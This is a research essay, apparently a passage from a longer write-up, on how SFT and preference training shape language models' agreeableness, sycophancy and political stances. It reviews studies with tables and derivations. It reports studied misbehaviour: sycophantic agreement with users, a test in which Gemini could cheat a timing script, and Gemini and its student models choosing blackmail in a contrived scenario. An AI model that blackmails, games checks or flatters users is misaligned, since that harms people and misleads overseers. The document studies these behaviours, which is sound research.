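For the original OLMo 7B, which Ai2 released in 2024, the paper has scores for the base model and for OLMo 7B Instruct, but not for the SFT checkpoint between them. Average agreeableness rose from 55.7 to 66.7. It rose with all three templates, by 19.1 points with the first, 11.4 with the second and only 2.6 with the third. The rise varies too much to count as clear by the rule used above, and either SFT or the later preference training could have produced it.

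OLMo's other scores show that a single template can be badly misleading. Its psychopathy score fell by 44.7 and 32.1 points with the first two templates but rose by 13.9 with the third, to 74.0. The third template alone would have suggested that assistant training made OLMo more callous. The increase in conscientiousness is more convincing, from an average of 60.2 to 87.3.

The OLMo base model's scores are also close to 50, the score for choosing at random (49.7 on Machiavellianism, 54.7 on narcissism and 56.1 on extraversion), so part of its rise in agreeableness may come from learning to answer multiple-choice questions. The same may be true of Llama 2, which scored 53.2 on agreeableness and 48.1 on psychopathy before SFT. Llama 2 also scored 75.6 on conscientiousness, so it wasn't guessing on everything, but its 23-point gain in agreeableness probably reflects both a change in character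 and better test-taking.

Setting all the base models beside their assistants supports this reading:

| Base model | Agreeableness | Assistant | Agreeableness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.2 | Llama 2-Chat | 76.2 | +23.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.2 | Tulu 2 after DPO | 75.4 | +22.2 |
| OLMo 7B | 55.7 | OLMo 7B Instruct | 66.7 | +11.0 |
| Gemma 2B | 58.5 | Gemma 2B Instruct | 70.5 | +12.0 |
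| Llama 3 8B | 71.5 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 76.6 | +5.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.8 | Mistral 7B Instruct | 72.4 | −1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.8 | Zephyr | 67.2 | −6.6 |

The base models' scores span about 21 points, and the assistants' scores span only 10. Models that start low gain a lot, while those that start above 70 gain little or drop. How much a score rises during SFT may depend as much on the base model as on the demonstrations. Tulu 2 started more than 20 points below the range where assistants usually end up, while Mistral was already in that range. Mistral 7B Instruct is a later version than the base model in the table, so that pair is not an exact match.

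Lee and colleagues also found that agreeableness scores rise with general ability. Across a small set of models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, agreeableness correlated with some standard benchmarks at above 0.9. This can't separate the effect of ability from that of training, because there were so few models and the strongest had also had the most assistant training. The result is consistent with the possibility that a base model needs a certain level of competence before TRAIT can detect any leaning towards kind answers.

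This only partly undermines the Tulu 2 result. If SFT had merely taught Llama 2 to answer more decisively, its existing leanings should have become stronger. On extraversion, however, Llama 2 leaned slightly towards the high options, at 55.1, while Tulu 2 after SFT leaned firmly towards the low ones, at 35.3. Better test-taking alone would not obviously reverse a preference, so the demonstrations, or something SFT drew out of the base model, must have changed which answers the model favoured.

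### How far the results carry

The TRAIT scores for successive training stages come from two families of 7-billion-parameter models released in 2023. The researchers tested only one training run per stage in each family. Repeating SFT or DPO with the same data in a different random order might give a somewhat different profile, and nobody has measured how different. Variation across templates reflects noise from testing a model, not from training it. A 23-point jump would probably appear again in a second run, but Zephyr's 6.5-point fall in agreeableness is less certain to.

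No later study appears to have repeated the comparison with TRAIT at all three stages. *Alignment Pretraining* used the test on 6.9-billion-parameter models, but only before assistant training and once both SFT and DPO were complete.

The closest later work measures sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and go along with their views. That is related to agreeableness but not the same thing. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the checkpoints of Tulu 3, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, a small open model, in three ways. One test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Another measures how often it sides with an opinion the user has stated. The third judges replies to people seeking advice, for instance on whether they validate the person's feelings and accept the person's account of the situation. These are the percentages for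 the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3:

| Test | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Sycophantic advice | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The advice test comes closest to measuring an agreeable manner, and its scores change in almost the same way as Tulu 2's agreeableness, with a jump of 27 points during SFT and then hardly any change. SmolLM3 went from 41.2 to 76.6 during SFT and to 74.2 after preference training. As with TRAIT, the base scores are the least reliable. Yang and colleagues gave the base models a plain question-and-answer prompt instead of a chat format, and scored only their coherent replies.

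In one of the other two tests, Tulu 3 became less likely to abandon a correct answer at both the SFT and DPO stages, so assistant training does not make a model more yielding in every respect. In the other, which tested opinions, DPO contributed substantially. Yang and colleagues emphasise that SFT checkpoints reach at least 92% of the preference-trained model's score in every comparison, but that percentage compares total scores, and base Tulu 3 already sided with the user 72.1% of the time. SFT accounts for 12.7 points of the 19.9-point rise from that baseline, or 64%, and DPO for the remaining 36%.

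Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a much larger effect with a different measure. The rate at which Olmo 3 7B agreed with users more than doubled during DPO.

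## Who wrote the demonstrations, and does it matter?

Tulu 2's agreeableness rose by about 23 points during SFT, before its developers used any preference training. But SFT may have passed on a manner that preference training had produced in another model. OpenAI's GPT models wrote about two thirds of Tulu 2's demonstrations, and those models had already been through RLHF. People wrote very little of the conversation that Tulu 2 learned from, so the rise may not show that people can make a model agreeable by writing good example replies.

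### Where the replies came from

Hired writers produced two of the best-known sets of demonstrations. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, an early assistant, from its GPT-3 base model. OpenAI used a screening test to choose 40 contractors, who wrote replies to about 13,000 prompts. Some prompts came from people trying out earlier versions of the model, and the contractors made up the rest. The contractors were demonstrating behaviour that OpenAI wanted, so even these replies reflect a judgement about how a good assistant talks.

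For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues began SFT with public instruction data, then set aside millions of examples from third-party datasets in favour of 27,540 from annotation vendors. In the examples they publish, the annotator wrote both the prompt and the answer. *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) traces the same 27,540 examples to 1,836 tasks in FLAN, a collection of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. This contradicts Meta's account, and Meta is the better source on its own data.

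Meta also found that the choice of vendor could markedly change the finished model, so it matters who writes the demonstrations even when all the writers are people. It then compared 180 demonstrations with the SFT model's own answers and found that the answers were often about as good. After that, it stopped collecting demonstrations and put more of its annotators' time into preference judgements.

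The open model families mostly used demonstrations written by other models. Ivison and colleagues list 114,046 examples from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations, as the largest part of Tulu 2's set. Four smaller datasets of GPT output bring the total to about 214,000, or 65% of the examples. FLAN supplies another 30%. Human-written chat makes up 2.7%, mainly from Open Assistant, a volunteer project, and LIMA, a small curated collection. The 65% probably understates GPT's influence. SFT trains on every word of a reply, so long replies count for more, and ShareGPT conversations are often long while many FLAN answers are short.

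Zephyr's demonstrations contain no human-written replies. Tunstall and colleagues started with UltraChat, 1.47 million dialogues that GPT-3.5-Turbo generated, and filtered them to about 200,000.

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) kept existing replies written by a person or a leading model. For other prompts, they usually had GPT-4o write new replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions to one set of programming problems. Only 1.8% of the 939,344 prompts come from Open Assistant, No Robots (a set by expert annotators) and the developers' own handwritten examples. The share rises to about 22% if we also count FLAN and Aya, a multilingual collection, as human-written.

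For Olmo 3, Google DeepMind reports that two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote the replies in a random sample of 10,000 prompts.

| Model | SFT examples | Main authors of the replies | Share written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 13,000 | Contractors | All |
| Llama 2-Chat | 27,540, after a start on public data | Vendors' annotators | All of the 27,540 |
| Tulu 2 | 326,154 | GPT models | About 3% as chat, plus 30% from FLAN |
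| Zephyr | About 200,000 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | None |
| Tulu 3 | 939,344 | GPT-4o, GPT-4 and other models | 2% to 22%, depending on what counts |
| Olmo 3 (sample) | 10,000 | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek R1 | None |

We know least about the two sets from hired writers. Meta did not release Llama 2's SFT checkpoint, and the SFT checkpoints that researchers can test were trained mostly on demonstrations generated by other models.

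### How preferences can reach a model through demonstrations

A teacher model generates demonstrations for training another model, the student. Tunstall and colleagues list GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 as RLHF models, so the teachers for Zephyr and most of Tulu 2 had already learned from preferences.

Suppose that, for the user panicking about a presentation, OpenAI's labelers preferred the warm reply to the blunt one, and RLHF made ChatGPT warmer as a result. If a user posted such a conversation on ShareGPT, it could end up in Tulu 2's demonstrations. Tulu 2 would learn the warm reply by imitation and never see the blunt one, even though ChatGPT wrote warmly because labelers had preferred the warm reply.

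It was still SFT that raised Tulu 2's score. We don't know whether it would have done so with replies from people or models whose style had not been influenced by preference training.

Inheritance could also help explain why DPO changed Tulu 2's scores so little. GPT-4 rated the replies in UltraFeedback, the preference dataset for both Tulu 2 and Zephyr. If GPT-4 gives higher ratings to replies that sound like a GPT model's, a model that already writes that way has less to learn from those ratings. But inheritance can't fully explain the result, because Zephyr also learned from a GPT model during SFT and its trait profile still changed considerably during DPO.

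### The GPT-3 series

OpenAI's old GPT-3 series offers the closest test of whether contractors' demonstrations determine a model's personality profile before any reward is used. *RealBehavior* (2023) gave two Big Five questionnaires to three models in the series, text-davinci-001, 002 and 003. The models rated how accurately each statement described them, and *RealBehavior* converted the ratings to scores from 1 to 5. Emotional stability, one of the five traits, is the opposite of neuroticism.

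| Trait and questionnaire | 001 (supervised) | 002 (supervised) | 003 (RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness, IPIP-NEO-120 | 2.66 | 2.89 | 4.20 |
| Agreeableness, Big Five markers | 3.42 | 3.51 | 4.39 |
| Conscientiousness, IPIP-NEO-120 | 2.95 | 3.25 | 4.67 |
| Conscientiousness, Big Five markers | 3.21 | 3.42 | 4.73 |
| Emotional stability, IPIP-NEO-120 | 2.12 | 2.11 | 2.61 |
| Emotional stability, Big Five markers | 2.48 | 2.55 | 3.77 |

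Between 85% and 91% of the rise in agreeableness from 001 to 003 came in the last step, when OpenAI added RLHF, which is the opposite of the Tulu 2 pattern. The study attributes the rise to RLHF and argues that "harmlessness", a usual goal of RLHF, is closely related to agreeableness and conscientiousness. It also describes the gains in emotional stability as slow, but on the Big Five markers that trait rose by 1.22 points in the last step, more than agreeableness did, so RLHF may have made the model's answers more favourable in general.

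The two supervised models mostly chose the neutral option, and only 003 began to use the ends of the scale. That accounts for part of the change, and it makes the supervised models' answers look noncommittal more than disagreeable. But greater use of the ends of the scale doesn't by itself explain why 003 moved so far towards the agreeable end, while its extraversion score barely changed on the IPIP-NEO-120.

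The study's Cronbach's alphas for agreeableness, 0.90 on one questionnaire and 0.95 on the other, are less reassuring than they look because the "respondents" were the same three models at five temperature settings. If 003 scores much higher than the others on nearly every statement, that gap alone can produce a high alpha, even if answers within each model don't fit together well.

The supervised models learned from model outputs as well as contractors' demonstrations. OpenAI's model index, quoted in discussion of the forum post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, describes their training method, FeedME, as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives a similar description of text-davinci-002 and says that OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement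 learning against a reward model.

Choosing only top-rated outputs is close to rejection sampling, except that people do the scoring directly, so human preferences had already shaped the data for 001 and 002. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's alignment team, said that the outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with "very few samples from base models if any". Some of those earlier models may have been trained with RLHF, but OpenAI did not say.

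If anything, the top-rated outputs should have made the supervised models more agreeable, so they don't explain the low scores. The results are therefore some evidence against the claim that contractors' demonstrations are enough. But 001 and 002 also started from different base models, and 002's had extra training on code. *RealBehavior* did not test a base model, so we can't tell how much either supervised model had already gained over its base model.

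Li and colleagues did test base GPT-3, using the BFI. Its agreeableness was 3.30, compared with 3.87 for text-davinci-003 and an average of 3.78 for people in the United States. We can't compare the 3.30 directly with the scores above, because the questionnaire and prompts were different. The study also counted an answer as "agree" if the model merely repeated the statement, which a base model is especially likely to do. Text-davinci-003 scored better than GPT-3 on psychopathy, which fell from 2.93 to 2.51, but worse on Machiavellianism, which rose from 3.13 to 3.54, and narcissism, which rose from 3.02 to 3.49.

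The InstructGPT contractors may also have had few chances to show warmth in their demonstrations. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted customers' prompts by use, only 8.4% were chat, while 45.6% were requests to generate text, such as a story. A contractor who writes a story doesn't show the model how to treat an anxious user. Tulu 2 learned from more than 100,000 ChatGPT conversations, so it had far more examples of an assistant talking to people. The two series might differ because of the content of their demonstrations, regardless of who wrote them.

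### Gemini after SFT alone

More recent evidence comes from a much stronger family of models. In 2026, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team trained the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's usual SFT data, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The team then compared the resulting models with the production versions, which had been through every stage of training.

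The team tested several kinds of behaviour:

- **Dilemmas.** How often did the model make the wrong decision when a prompt put its alignment to the test, and how often did it recognise the situation as a test?
- **Safety.** How often did it answer harmful requests, or refuse harmless ones that only looked dangerous?
- **Cheating.** The model had to speed up a program, with a script it couldn't edit timing the result. Did it find an illegitimate way to get a good time?
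- **Ordinary use.** Other models checked its replies to 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users for various unwanted behaviours.

The SFT-only and production models behaved remarkably alike across these tests, which the team had not expected. The team concluded that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, and it now plans to intervene more at the SFT stage. It warns that this may not be true of other model families or later Gemini versions.

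This fits the Tulu 2 result and shows that the pattern is not limited to small models from 2023. But the tests did not include a personality questionnaire, and a model could keep the same refusal rate while becoming warmer or colder. The comparison also can't rule out that the behaviour came from earlier models. If earlier Gemini models wrote much of the SFT data, reinforcement learning could have shaped the behaviour in those models, and SFT could then have passed it on. The team's next experiments suggest that SFT can do this.

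### Swapping the teacher

To separate the effect of the prompts from that of the replies, Google DeepMind kept the prompts fixed and changed who answered them. The team studied three habits that SFT-only Gemini shows and some other models don't:

- **Negative emotion.** The team repeatedly told the model that it was wrong, and another model rated the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.
- **Date confusion.** The model summarised documents from 2026, and the team counted how often it doubted that the year was really 2026. There were 800 prompts.
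- **Blackmail.** In a contrived scenario, the model had an opportunity to blackmail someone.

The team drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and prepared four sets of replies. One kept the original replies by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other three. The team then trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on each set separately.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the teacher and largely disappeared with other teachers. The prompts and the student were the same each time, so the teachers' replies must have caused the difference. Teachers that scored higher on these habits also tended to have students that scored higher.

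However, the students showed less date confusion than their teachers and more blackmail. Students also picked up habits from teachers with different starting weights. This counts against "subliminal learning" as the explanation, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from unrelated data because the two models began with the same weights.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team replaced Gemini's SFT prompts with Olmo's, while the choice of teacher made little difference. The base model also seemed to matter, because Olmo trained on Olmo's data showed less negative emotion than Gemini trained on the same replies. The team did not establish whether changing the prompts reduced negative emotion because Olmo's left the behaviour undefined or because Gemini's included conversations that provoked frustrated replies.

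Of the three habits, negative emotion is the closest to a Big Five trait, neuroticism. We therefore can't assume that a student inherits its whole trait profile from the teacher. Agreeableness might follow the teacher, as date confusion did, or depend more on which situations the prompts cover. We can't tell which from the Tulu 2 scores, because its prompts and its teachers' replies came together.

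Olmo's low blackmail score may partly reflect limited ability, because it almost never noticed the opportunity. The Gemini student trained on Olmo's data noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students but was the least likely to use it, so the replies do seem to have reduced that student's tendency to blackmail.

### Why removing bad examples often fails

If a habit comes from demonstrations, deleting the demonstrations that show it ought to remove it. The team found that this often doesn't work.

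Among the 10,000 prompts, it identified 734 where either the Gemini or the Olmo reply mentioned a date. It then tried four combinations:

| Replies to the 734 date prompts | Replies to the other prompts | Date confusion in the student? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | Yes |
| Olmo | Gemini | No |
| Deleted | Gemini | Yes, almost unchanged |
| Deleted | Olmo | No |

Replacing Gemini's answers to the date prompts removed the habit, but deleting those prompts barely affected it. Likewise, replacing its answers to 540 role-play prompts removed the blackmail, but deleting the prompts barely affected it. The team suspects that Gemini blackmails because it tends to play along with a scenario, and that students learn this tendency from its role-play replies.

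Deletion may have failed for several reasons. A filter may catch the obvious examples but miss mild ones, which the student may then generalise from. Another possible explanation is the persona selection model, in which training amounts to working out what sort of character would have written the data. Even without the date prompts, more than 9,000 replies still point to a character like Gemini, and the student may fill in the missing habits to match. Or the remaining data may contain no examples of how to handle dates, so the student falls back on what it learned in pretraining. Replacing the replies avoids all three problems because it shows the student something else to do in exactly those situations.

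The experiments don't settle which explanation is right. When the team mixed Gemini and Olmo replies at random, date confusion rose steadily with the overall share of Gemini replies, which the team takes as mild evidence for something like persona selection. But using Gemini's replies for just 89 prompts about harmful requests, fewer than 1% of the total, was enough to increase blackmail.

Deletion does work in some cases. Tunstall and colleagues filtered out Zephyr's stock phrase about lacking personal experiences. When Lambert and colleagues left out Tulu 3's safety data, about 12% of its demonstrations, the 8-billion-parameter SFT model's average safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7. The rest of the data evidently didn't make up for the missing examples of refusal.

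Agreeableness would probably be hard to filter out of the demonstrations. A developer could delete every reply that consoles an upset user, but the remaining answers about recipes and spreadsheets would still be patient and polite. A better test would be to keep the prompts fixed, as Google DeepMind did, and have contractors, GPT-4 and a model without preference training each answer all of them. Researchers could then train the same base model on each set of replies and compare the TRAIT scores.

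### Models trained only on human writing

A simpler test would use existing datasets. People wrote the replies in Dolly, Open Assistant and No Robots, and most of those in LIMA. Training a model on one of these sets, with no preference training, would show how agreeable human demonstrations can make a model without a preference-trained teacher. None of the personality studies discussed so far includes such a model.

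There is a related comparison for toxicity. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) trained LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, on different sets of demonstrations and measured how often it produced toxic text about various groups of people. These are the results for the 30-billion-parameter version:

| Training | Toxic outputs |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 85.7% |
| Human-written mixture | 34.5% |
| ShareGPT | 0.1% |

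Training on human-written replies reduced toxic text about 60% as much as training on ShareGPT did, so demonstrations can make a model much less hostile without a preference-trained teacher. The rest of ShareGPT's effect could come from ChatGPT, which wrote its replies. If so, the model did not simply copy ChatGPT, because ChatGPT itself produced toxic text 27.7% of the time on the same test.

The type of example could also explain the gap. The human-written mixture included conversations from Open Assistant and Dolly, but it also included FLAN, whose academic exercises give a model little practice in responding to hostile prompts. ShareGPT is all chat. To isolate the effect of the author, researchers would need to have people and ChatGPT answer the same prompts.

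## Why would demonstrations move traits more than preference pairs do?

SFT raises the probability of everything in a demonstration, including its tone, while preference training responds to the differences between replies. Most versions of preference training also penalise the model for moving away from the SFT checkpoint. If both replies in a typical pair are equally warm, training on that pair should do little to make the model warmer or colder. That would explain why Tulu 2's agreeableness rose during SFT and then stayed level during DPO. Zephyr is harder to explain, because its trait profile changed considerably during DPO on the same preference dataset.

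### What SFT changes

Training works by lowering a number called the loss. For a prompt x and a demonstration y, made up of the words w1, w2, w3 and so on, the SFT loss is:

loss = −log P(y | x) = −log P(w1 | x) − log P(w2 | x, w1) − log P(w3 | x, w1, w2) − …

P is the probability that the model gives to each word, given the prompt and the words before it. Developers average the loss over all the demonstrations. A word with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a word at 0.01 adds 4.6, so training adjusts the model most for the words it gave the lowest probability.

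In the example of the user panicking about a presentation, a base model may seldom begin its reply by calling the panic normal. If the demonstration begins that way, those words add a lot to the loss, and SFT makes them much more likely. It also makes the advice to do one run-through and then rest much more likely. The formula doesn't separate what a reply recommends from how kindly it does so, and the model learns both.

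The formula also has no term for the model's earlier behaviour. If 76% of the demonstrations for prompts like this one are warm, the average loss is lowest when the model is warm 76% of the time, whether it started at 20% or 95%.

### What RLHF changes

RLHF depends on a reward model, which gives each reply y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual way to fit one. It assumes that the chance of a labeler preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

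P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal rewards give a chance of 50%, and a gap of 2 in A's favour gives 88%. RLHF then trains the assistant to maximise:

average reward − β × KL(new model, SFT model)

The KL divergence measures how far the new model has moved from the SFT model. It is the average of log [P_new(y | x) / P_SFT(y | x)] over replies the new model writes. It is zero when the two models behave the same, and it grows when the new model often writes replies that the SFT model would rarely have written. The coefficient β sets how heavily the divergence counts against the reward.

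This problem has an exact solution:

P_new(y | x) = P_SFT(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best possible model therefore gives each reply its probability under the SFT model, multiplied by a factor that depends on the reply's reward. If every reply to a prompt has the same reward, all the factors are equal and the probabilities don't change, however high the reward is.

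### An illustration with warm and blunt replies

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that an SFT model answers the panicking user warmly 76% of the time and bluntly 24% of the time. The odds of a warm reply are 76 to 24, or about 3.2. Suppose also that all the warm replies have one reward and all the blunt replies have another. Dividing the solution for warm replies by the solution for blunt ones makes Z(x) cancel, which leaves a simple rule:

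new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap / β)

These are the results when β is 0.1, a common setting:

| Reward gap (warm minus blunt) | How often labelers prefer the warm reply | Odds multiplied by | Warm replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 48.8% | 0.61 | 66% |
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 76% |
| 0.05 | 51.2% | 1.65 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 148 | 99.8% |

With no gap, the model stays at the 76% it learned from demonstrations. SFT on new demonstrations, half warm and half blunt, would move it towards 50%. This is the main reason to expect demonstrations to set a trait and preference training to leave it unchanged.

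But the table shows that the penalty for leaving the SFT model is weak. If labelers preferred the warm reply only 51 times in 100, the share of warm replies would still rise by 8 points. If they preferred it 62 times in 100, the model would be warm almost every time. So the penalty alone can't explain why a trait doesn't change. Either the average reward gap for that trait must be very close to zero, or training must stop well before it reaches the solution. Real training runs are short and use small steps, so it's quite possible that they stop early.

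The effect also depends on how often the SFT model already gave warm replies. If it did so only 5% of the time, a gap of 0.05 would raise that to just 8%. Preference training can make a rare manner common, but it needs a much clearer preference.

### What DPO changes

DPO aims at the same solution without a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula above so that the reward depends on how much the new model has raised or lowered a reply's probability. For a pair of replies, this gives the loss:

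loss = −log σ(β × [log (P_new(chosen) / P_SFT(chosen)) − log (P_new(rejected) / P_SFT(rejected))])

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. At the start of training, the new model and the SFT model are the same, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. Training lowers the loss by making the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

The DPO loss depends only on a difference between the chosen and rejected replies, so whatever they share tends to drop out. If both begin "That sounds stressful", the model gives those words the same probability in each reply, and the two probabilities cancel exactly. If both are warm throughout but only one gives sound advice, DPO mostly teaches the model to give sound advice. The cancellation is less exact after the replies diverge, because the model is then predicting words from different preceding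 text. But if chosen and rejected replies are equally warm across the dataset, the pushes towards and away from warmth should roughly balance.

DPO also puts less weight on pairs that it has already learned to separate. The weight starts at 0.5 for every pair and falls to 0.12 by the time the bracketed difference, multiplied by β, reaches 2. SFT doesn't compare a demonstration with a rejected reply, and it keeps raising the demonstration's probability as long as that probability is below 1.

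A controlled experiment by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, supports this account of the two methods. It used survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States answer differently. The researchers first trained eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B with SFT, varying the share of Democratic answers in the training data from 0% to 100%. After this training, the Democratic share of the copies' own answers ranged from 0% to 99%, counting only answers that matched either party's majority. The researchers then trained each copy again on new mixtures.

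A second round of SFT largely erased the starting preference. All eleven copies became evenly split when Democratic answers made up 40% to 60% of the new data. But after DPO on balanced data, the copies stayed close to where they had started. DPO brought a strongly partisan copy back to an even split only when the other party's answers were a clear majority of the data.

So DPO could change these opinions, but only when the data consistently favoured one side. When one party's answers were in the majority in the SFT data, models gave them even more often than the data did on the questions covered in training. DPO exaggerated the majority in a similar way. If tone behaves as these opinions did, a modest lean towards warmth in demonstrations could produce a larger lean in the model.

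### How opinions change during ordinary training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked opinions through both stages with more realistic data. They trained four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion) and saved checkpoints throughout.

At each checkpoint, the model answered 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. The questions came from a dataset that people in 75 countries helped write. The model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%. The study defines a stance's drift as the change in its average probability between two checkpoints.

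The SFT experiments compared WildChat, which contains real conversations between users and ChatGPT, with Alpaca, which contains task instructions and answers that text-davinci-003 generated. Among the examples related to the 11 topics, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% refused to take a position and 38% were balanced discussions.

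The models picked up these leanings quickly. On immigration, SFT on WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's neutral share by 38 percentage points, and that share was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. SFT on Alpaca raised the neutral share by 1 point and the supportive share by 15. Both runs started from the same base model, so the demonstrations caused the difference.

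Bhatia and colleagues then applied three kinds of preference training to the SFT models:

- **PPO**, or proximal policy optimization, is a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, used here with the KL penalty.
- **DPO** uses the loss above.
- **SimPO**, or simple preference optimization, also learns directly from pairs, but it has no reference model. It compares the average log-probability per word of the two replies and tries to make the chosen one higher by a fixed margin.

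They report that preference training on UltraFeedback caused little or no drift. These are the changes for the Llama model that had learned from WildChat, in percentage points, in the order support, neutral, oppose:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5, −5, +1 | +7, −13, +6 | +11, −10, 0 |
| Immigration | +11, −10, 0 | +2, −12, +10 | +18, −17, −1 |
| Climate change action | +20, −18, −1 | +1, −10, +10 | +27, −24, −3 |

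Most of these changes are smaller than the 38-point shift from SFT on WildChat, but "little or no" is too strong for some of them. SimPO raised support for climate action by 27 points, and PPO raised it by 20. SimPO also raised support for immigration by 18 points, more than the 15-point rise from SFT on Alpaca, though the starting models were different. All three methods made the model less neutral on every topic in the table, partly reversing the effect of SFT on WildChat.

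The researchers saw similar trends with HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. They attribute these trends to the small value gap in standard preference data, meaning that the chosen and rejected replies express nearly the same values. They found very little distance between the stances of the two replies for most pairs in both datasets.

### What happens when the replies disagree

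To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a wide value gap. They took 9,453 prompts related to the 11 topics and had a Qwen model write two replies to each, one supporting the topic and one opposing it. They made two versions of the dataset, one with the supportive reply always chosen and one with it always rejected.

The table gives the average drift towards the chosen stance across all 11 topics, calculated from the study's detailed results:

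| SFT model | Chosen stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B, WildChat | Support | 0 | +42 | +17 |
| Llama 3 3B, WildChat | Oppose | +5 | +49 | +1 |
| Qwen 3 4B, WildChat | Support | −2 | +44 | +15 |
| Qwen 3 4B, WildChat | Oppose | +1 | +23 | 0 |
| Llama 3 3B, Alpaca | Support | +5 | +11 | +2 |
| Llama 3 3B, Alpaca | Oppose | +36 | +27 | +2 |

With DPO, the value gap clearly mattered. The largest change was on abortion, where the Llama model trained on WildChat became 90 percentage points more likely to oppose it. A rise that large, such as from 5% to 95%, multiplies the odds by at least 361. By the rule in the worked example, that requires a reward gap of only about 0.6 at the β of 0.1 used here. The preference data favoured one side every time, so it could easily produce a gap that large.

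Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strongly reinforces a stance that the SFT model already leans towards, but moves the model only partway towards an unfamiliar one. This fits the immigration results, where support rose by 53 points in one condition and opposition rose by 46 in the other, but it doesn't hold for every topic. The same model drifted further towards opposition than towards support on six of the 11 topics, including the death penalty, where the shifts were 81 and 30 points.

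PPO hardly moved the models trained on WildChat, and the study concludes that it largely preserves what SFT has taught. The Alpaca results show that this isn't always true. When the data favoured opposition, PPO moved the Alpaca-trained model more than DPO did, by up to 54 points on economic and social policy. The study reports identical drift sizes for the Alpaca-trained Llama and Qwen models, probably by mistake, so it is unclear which of the two PPO moved this much.

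One possible reason is that PPO learns only from replies the model itself writes. A model that nearly always declines to take sides will rarely write an opposing reply, so the reward model can seldom reward one. Liu and colleagues suggest something similar for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), another reinforcement learning method, which compares several of the model's own answers. When most of the answers are the same, their rewards hardly differ, so the model learns little. Some of their strongly partisan models never returned to an even split with GRPO, whatever the data mixture.

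### Does the penalty explain the difference between PPO and DPO?

Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty. However, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that DPO implicitly includes a version of the same penalty through its reference model. The experiment used a β of 0.05 for PPO and 0.1 for DPO, so in theory PPO was free to move further.

The training settings may matter more. The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO or SimPO. SimPO has no reference model to limit how far it drifts, yet it usually moved stances much less than DPO did. The methods differ in other ways, so the learning rate may not fully explain the gap, but the comparison doesn't show that PPO inherently moves stances less than DPO.

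The study's remark about β in DPO also needs correcting, because a smaller β weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model and so produces a larger change. Bhatia and colleagues describe β this way for PPO, but for DPO they write that a smaller β produces less drift because the model stays closer to the reference. In the worked example, a reward gap of 0.05 raises the share of warm replies from 76% to 77% when β is 1, to 84% when β is 0.1, and to 90% when β is 0.05.

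They do report an experiment consistent with their remark. Smaller values of β could reduce drift in a short run because β also scales DPO's updates, although common training software partly compensates for this. But any such reduction would come from stopping early, and would not mean that a small β keeps a model close to its SFT checkpoint.

### An opinion is not a trait

*Value Drifts* measures a model's stances on political and moral issues, while agreeableness concerns how it treats people. The same position on immigration can be expressed politely or rudely, and refusing to take a side might count as tact in one test and unhelpfulness in another. The study shows that demonstrations can set stances that standard preference data mostly leaves in place, but it doesn't show that the same is true of agreeableness.

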